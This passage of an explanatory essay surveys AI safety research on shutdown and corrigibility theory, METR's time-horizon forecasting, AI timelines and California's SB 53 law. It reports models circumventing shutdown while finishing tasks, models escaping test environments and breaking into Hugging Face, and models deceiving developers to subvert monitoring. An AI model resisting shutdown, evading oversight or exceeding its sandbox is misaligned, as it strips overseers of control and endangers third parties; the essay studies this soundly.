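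Neutrality may also make agents less useful. The grid agents scored 11% or 18% higher than conventionally trained ones on new grids, depending on the training algorithm, but this score measures only how well an agent does for the run length it chose. The philosopher David Thorstad points out that it ignores what the agent gives up by choosing a shorter run. In an example from his *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five and lets the agent collect a second coin. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the longer run offered a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which they have not yet tested. The loss of usefulness is probably smallest when people decide how long an agent runs, and largest when the agent is supposed to keep itself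 running.

### Whether the theory describes trained networks

A neural network has no utility function that an engineer can read or edit, so it isn't obvious how theorems about ideal agents apply to it. Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to extend them to trained agents. They assume that a trained agent has some reward function that fits its training, and that all such functions are equally likely. In a new situation, the agent can either shut down or go to states that it can revisit forever. If the agent cares enough about the future, swapping the rewards for shutdown and one of those states turns any function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. With ten such states, the functions that favour staying on outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least ten to one.

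Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake it has never encountered, because networks learn general features such as what theft is. Similarly, a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests may honour them in new situations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that facts about most variations of an agent's values reveal little about how the agent will behave.

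Thorstad also argues that Thornley's first theorem leaves out the request itself. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to not eating it, and still drop it when told to. Likewise, an urgent request to shut down gives an agent evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human wishes has a further reason to comply. The argument from evidence is the same as in the off-switch game, so Carey's objection applies here too. An agent with a bad enough model of human wishes won't draw the right conclusion from the request. Thorstad replies to such worries that failing to do everything people want is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe. That seems right, but it makes safety depend on at least some of the alignment that an off switch is supposed to work without.

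The experiments Thorstad reviews have mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to shut down. Most of this behaviour looks more like confusion about which instruction to follow than like an agent protecting a fixed goal, but it shows that a trained network can obstruct its own shutdown just by trying to finish a task.

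Soares and colleagues did not claim to describe real systems; they called their models toys and thought the eventual theory of corrigibility would probably look nothing like theirs. Thornley's defence is more ambitious. It holds that the theorems need only describe how an agent behaves, not how it works inside, and that they list conditions of which a safe agent must break at least one. This answers the charge of irrelevance well, and POST is the best evidence for it, since the idea came from a theorem and then changed the behaviour of real networks. But the defence gives less support for using the theorems as forecasts, because they assume stable preferences and the models in Schlatter's experiment changed their behaviour with the wording of a prompt. The theorems may fit better if future agents pursue long-term goals more consistently.

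### What became of the programme

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported Soares's and Carey's work, focused on agent foundations from 2013. It moved towards more engineering-heavy alignment research between 2017 and 2020, and later prioritised policy and public communication. It now argues for halting the development of frontier AI. Its agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team as part of its change of strategy, and that he had gone a little over a month without work or new funding.

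MIRI's finances have since improved. According to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it missed its $6 million fundraising target, but one donor then gave $2.9 million and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Little of this money is likely to go to agent foundations, since the plans for 2026 in *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* centre on communications and governance.

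The research continues on a small scale elsewhere. Thornley is now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Two programmes that support AI safety research, the Future Impact Group and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, helped Cullen and colleagues start their experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation granted $500,000 for 2021–2025 to a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that studies decision theory and game theory for advanced AI. A five-day conference planned for about 35 people also took place there in March 2026, according to *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025).

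Two papers from 2025 add to the theory. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends the 2015 results on shutdown resistance to agents that see only part of their surroundings. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* adds shutdown instructions to a game in which an AI assists a human, and combines the uncertainty that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relied on with the incomplete preferences that Thornley proposed.

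## Forecasting: measuring the length of tasks that AI can finish

The shutdown theorems concern agents that can plan well enough to interfere with their own off switch, so the urgency of the theorems depends on when such agents will exist. Forecasting helps people decide which safety problems to work on first and when safeguards must be ready. The researchers in the 2025 expert survey ranked forecasting new abilities above every other area.

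Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set itself a threshold, the point at which its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Those measures take time to build, so Anthropic has to predict when it will reach that threshold. Legislators who write capability thresholds into law also have to predict when AI will reach them.

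The best-known forecasting tool is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A task's length is how long it takes skilled people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR wanted a scale that could compare very weak models with very strong ones, which ordinary benchmarks can't do because new models soon get nearly full marks on them.

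### Timing people and fitting a curve

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take people a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. A program scores every task.

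Professionals with about five years' relevant experience attempted most of the tasks, spending 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.

Each model then tried each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the results, which gives the probability of success as

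*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* measures how quickly success falls with each doubling of length. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero, so *p* is one half.

Suppose a model has a 60-minute horizon and *β* is 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than an hour, so *p* = 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. For an 80% chance of success, *β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) must equal ln 4, about 1.39. The task must therefore be 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter than an hour, which is about 12 minutes. The real models' 80% horizons were likewise four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. For a 99% chance, the task can be only 18 seconds long.

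A "time horizon" describes how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent works on it. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent has a 50% chance of finishing every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

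The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. If that rate continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

### When models finish nearly every task

METR revised the task set in January 2026. The new version has 228 tasks, and using it lowered the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The table shows how the horizon has grown. Most of its figures come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

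| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | about 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement |

The last two figures are much less certain than the others. Estimating a horizon from the curve requires failures as well as successes, and METR was running out of tasks that models failed. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR acknowledged that even the larger set was nearly saturated. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that all measurements above 16 hours on this task set are unreliable. The measure therefore became least informative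 for the most capable models, which are the ones safety researchers most need to know about. This problem doesn't involve deception, although a model that failed on purpose would make its horizon look too short.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that the tasks look too easy only because METR asks for 50% success, and that plenty of headroom remains at 80% or 95%. He is right that a worker who fails half the time is unreliable. For some dangers, however, 50% is enough, because a hacker who can easily retry needs to succeed only once, though retrying would not help with tasks the model always fails.

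METR also created a measure with no maximum score, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best of them, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster.

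In November 2026 METR published a larger update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

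### Clean tasks, few long tasks and uncertain human times

The most common objection is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are so contrived that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The tasks rarely involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences.

Kwa and colleagues had checked part of this. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR has since found that models succeed substantially less often when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. These findings support the estimate of how fast models are improving better than the estimate of how long a task they can finish, though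 even the messier tasks in the first check could be scored by a program.

Data from inside AI companies provide a tougher test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of real research tasks that its agents completed on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through the midpoint of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The October figure is far below 16 hours, but the horizon doubled about every five months.

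Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data of this kind to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly misleading. He notes that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. The rough curves above also suggest slow growth, with an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, although extrapolating that far from two points is little better than a guess.

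The gap in level may come partly from whose time each organisation counts. METR times people who are new to the code. In a small experiment by Kwa and colleagues using some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At that ratio, 16 hours for a contractor would be roughly one to three hours for a maintainer, which is close to the OpenAI figure. The experiment was small and the comparison involves different models, but it suggests that METR's horizons are best read as the time a capable newcomer would need.

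A second objection is that a few tasks can move the result. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks once covered a crucial range of lengths, and most were hacking or machine-learning exercises of the kind AI companies train for. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. METR has been open about the noise, and its best answer is that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons themselves differed greatly.

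The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's figure instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty throughout the calculation. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Kwa and colleagues had likewise said that they trusted the slope more than any one model's horizon. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave its longest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

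METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 falls in that easier range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result is a good reason not to treat every doubling as equal progress.

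### How earlier forecasts turned out

Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling every 207 days would have given a horizon of about 4.9 hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and 4.9 hours is just below the confidence interval for that estimate. The original trend was therefore probably too slow, although the task set had changed in between.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, did allow for faster growth. In January 2026, starting from the five-hour horizon of the best model then measured, she predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of about 15 to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 more than doubled the five-hour horizon within weeks, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By May, Mythos Preview had reached the lower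 part of her range.

Forecasters without a trend line to follow made larger errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with proven records of predicting events. Some of the questions were about AI progress in mathematics. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. For the score that models reached by mid-2025 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance and the specialists 21.4%.

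The Brier score, a standard way to grade such forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. On the Olympiad, the superforecasters score (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95 and the specialists about 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would score 0.25. One surprise proves little, since events with an 8.6% chance do sometimes happen, but both groups underestimated AI on both mathematics questions. By late 2026 AI had moved well beyond contest problems and, as Rodriguez notes, had helped settle a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve for 87 years.

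Mathematics was not typical of the whole tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38. On the long-run questions, the specialists were more worried, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion had hardly moved either side. The short-run results give little reason to prefer one side's view of extinction to the other's.

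### The AI Futures Project's November update

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said at the end of 2025 that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave a date of around 2030. By April 2026 the group had moved its dates earlier again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

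The group's model originally relied on METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) called this method serviceable but very weak. Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether to expect the trend to speed up, and the answer can change the predicted date enormously. The group began to prefer estimates of how much AI already speeds up programmers' work.

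In November it sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than lose the AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

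Their main evidence is a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and staff. They estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A year earlier, the test scores of successive models, including three unreleased ones, had begun to rise about twice as steeply. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and guessed that AI's own contribution accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that guess, including much of what METR found most convincing.

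Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, or 80% of a doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). The same calculation at the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.4. Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards is 2, so we can't tell from METR's estimate whether the company has already crossed it.

The group then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

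| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

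The methods' agreement is weaker support than it looks, because they share some of the same recent evidence about AI companies' work. Lifland and colleagues also warn that staff may overrate the help they get. The first three methods, however, leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make the dates earlier. The group's record is also a reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and the group chose to believe METR's estimate. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

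### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on the pace of effects

On the day of that update, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They too expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's abilities will. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, and shortening them safely means reforming how regulators work.

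They also doubt the evidence for AI that rapidly improves itself. Most tests of AI's research ability use tasks with easily checked answers, and they see a "growing chasm" between performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. METR's November results on judgment support the same doubt, and METR's estimate for Anthropic also applies to easily measured tasks.

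This evidence casts more doubt on a superhuman researcher in 2027 than on the speed-up so far. An agent can save a laboratory a lot of time without producing a publishable idea, and OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs. Replacing every human researcher would take good judgment about what to study, which is where the models did worst. Still, the rejected papers show only what agents could do at the time, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

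Their argument about slow institutions is stronger for effects that depend on people adopting AI, such as new medicines or changes in employment, than for accidents during development. For example, some models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, before hospitals or employers had decided whether to use them. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow frontier development because they expect the danger to arise inside the laboratories. Kapoor and colleagues put more weight on making society resilient because they expect highly capable models to be widely available whatever any one company does.

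## Governance: California's law on frontier AI

Forecasts of dangerous abilities are of limited use if only the developers learn when their systems gain them. No federal law in the United States requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, has required limited reporting of such incidents since it took effect in January 2026. It also requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, though the companies decide most of what the plan contains.

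### From a survey of experts to a law

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, give a simple account of how safety practices become law. Companies try different practices, some become accepted as the best available, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators make them compulsory. To find out which practices already had support, they invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what AGI companies should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Fifty-one replied.

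The average rating was 1.39, and no statement had a negative average. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the statements' abstract wording raised agreement. It is easier to agree that outsiders should audit models than to agree on who should do it and what happens if a model fails. The 25 respondents from AI companies were more favourable than the academics (1.54 against 1.16), but the survey was anonymous and their answers don't commit their employers.

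Over the next year the leading companies turned several of these practices into written policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each policy named dangerous abilities to test for and described safeguards to add if a model had them, but the company could rewrite it at any time.

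State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a way to shut down their models, and would have made their liability for harm clearer, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers supported the bill, while Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

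Newsom then convened a group of experts, and in July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener used their report to expand SB 53, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. An analysis for the California Legislature described the expanded bill as narrower than SB 1047, with no specific standards for companies' safety plans. One draft required independent audits starting in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. That delay fits Critch's argument that a demand is hard to make into law until the means to meet it exist. Legislators later removed the audit requirement, and Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. The law still targets large models, though the legislature acknowledged in the text that smaller ones might need further laws.

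### Whom the law covers

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Performing that many operations would take about four months on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

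A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
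- evade the control of its developer or user.

A model could do all of these without deceiving anyone. The single-incident condition excludes harm that builds up gradually from many systems, the kind that worried Critch most.

### Duties, deadlines and penalties

| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Review every year; publish and justify important changes within 30 days |
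| Publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | No later than release |
| Include summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results in that report | Large frontier developers | No later than release |
| Send the state summaries of assessments of risks from using models internally | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
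| Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Tell a suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovery |

The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it stops people from stealing unreleased models. It must also cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

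Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks this rule, fails to publish or report what the law requires, or ignores its own framework. That maximum is less than 0.2% of the revenue a company needs to count as large. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which doesn't apply to smaller frontier developers, even though they must also report incidents.

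The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

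Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of people who qualify for the law's whistleblower protections. Other employees keep their existing right under California law to report violations. The gap therefore mainly affects someone outside the safety team, such as an engineer, who sees a serious danger that breaks no rule. This could easily happen, because the law requires so little of a company's actual safety measures.

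### Reporting an incident when nobody is hurt

A critical safety incident is one of four things:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
4. a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

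The fourth type is the only part of the law limited to cases where a model deceives. The first three also cover cases without deception, but only if they involve injury or harm on a huge scale. A developer therefore need not report that its model openly broke into several companies without hurting anyone, unless the damage is catastrophic. The four break-ins by Anthropic's models probably did not have to be reported for this reason, since Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of them.

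Treating deception more strictly makes sense, because a model that fools its monitors destroys the evidence people would need to notice a greater danger. But the rule is weakest against the models that are best at deceiving, because the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and a sufficiently capable model might prevent the discovery. Reports of openly reckless behaviour would be easier to obtain and could still warn the state about what such systems can do. Newsom's September 2026 executive order asked for recommendations to widen the definition to include loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack.

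### What happened to the experts' preferred practices

The survey's highest-rated practices did not become the law's strongest duties.

| Practice | Average rating | Treatment in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 | Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments, using methods they choose |
| Test for dangerous abilities | 1.9 | Large developers must describe how they define and assess dangerous levels of ability |
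| Have third parties audit models | 1.8 | No duty, but large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Restrict unsafe uses | 1.8 | Developers must publish any general restrictions, but need not have any |
| Use red teams, who attack a model to find its faults | 1.8 | No duty |
| Report safety incidents | 1.7 | A duty, for the four kinds of incident above |
| Pause development if a model shows dangerous abilities | 1.6 | No duty |
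| Treat internal deployment much like external deployment | 1.0 | Partly a duty, through the summaries sent to the state |

The law sets a reporting duty for internal deployment, which experts gave one of their lower ratings in 2023, but none for audits, which they rated 1.8. Expert support evidently mattered less than whether a practice was already common and whether companies would accept an obligation to follow it. The low rating for internal deployment now looks like a misjudgment, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins all happened during internal testing or before the public could use the models.

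### The European code of practice

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter is for models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk.

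The code also asks for a safety framework, in which a signatory must define in advance how much risk is acceptable. It must not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. Companies still propose the level themselves, but this rule is closer to a safety requirement than anything in SB 53. The public may learn less, however, because the EU's AI Office receives the full framework and signatories need only publish a summary where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risks.

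The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, such as damage to property. A company can therefore have to report a hacking incident even if no one is injured. The code also requires independent outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

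### The first year

It is hard to tell how well incident reporting works. In February 2026 the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official system and was giving companies interim contact details, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. The public cannot get incident reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The office's first annual report to the legislature is due on January 1, 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), and will contain only anonymised, combined information.

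The duty to follow a published framework has already led to a dispute. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accuses OpenAI of at least three breaches in 2026, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026). In May OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promises to rate each new model from one to three on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it complies with the law. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and says the newer document explains how its practices meet regulators' requirements. The Midas Project replies that the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control.

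If that is correct, the missing assessment matters more than the missing numbers, because several of OpenAI's models had just escaped their test environments. The dispute also shows that disclosure has some effect, since it let an outside group compare OpenAI's promises with its published results. But the group cannot take the case to court, and the maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million.

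California sued OpenAI on November 16, mainly under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company had created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena. The suit seeks $2,500 per violation, monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

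Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled out one company over a problem every major laboratory had found, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The case points to a limit of SB 53, whose penalty section provides for fines but not for orders to test models more safely.

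The federal government has also opposed the law. President Donald Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state regulation of AI. Wiener called the effort to block state rules without federal ones "absurd", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to prevent state regulation, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override SB 53, and the act does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. SB 53 was still in effect in November 2026.

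### Disclosure without a required level of safety

A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak framework and following it. Because the law requires companies to follow what they publish, a cautious legal department has a reason to promise less. Winshell argued in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) that industry lobbying had weakened the law's safety and liability provisions.

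In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement such laws, Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend the approach as a way to gather evidence. They argue that rules written too early may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed. Disclosure lets governments learn from the companies, which have much of the expertise, and check their claims. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

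This defence is convincing for problems where nobody yet knows what a good rule would be, such as measuring whether a model might escape control. It is weaker for break-ins like Anthropic's, which came from badly isolated test environments, because a state could require companies to check that their tests are isolated without waiting for more research.

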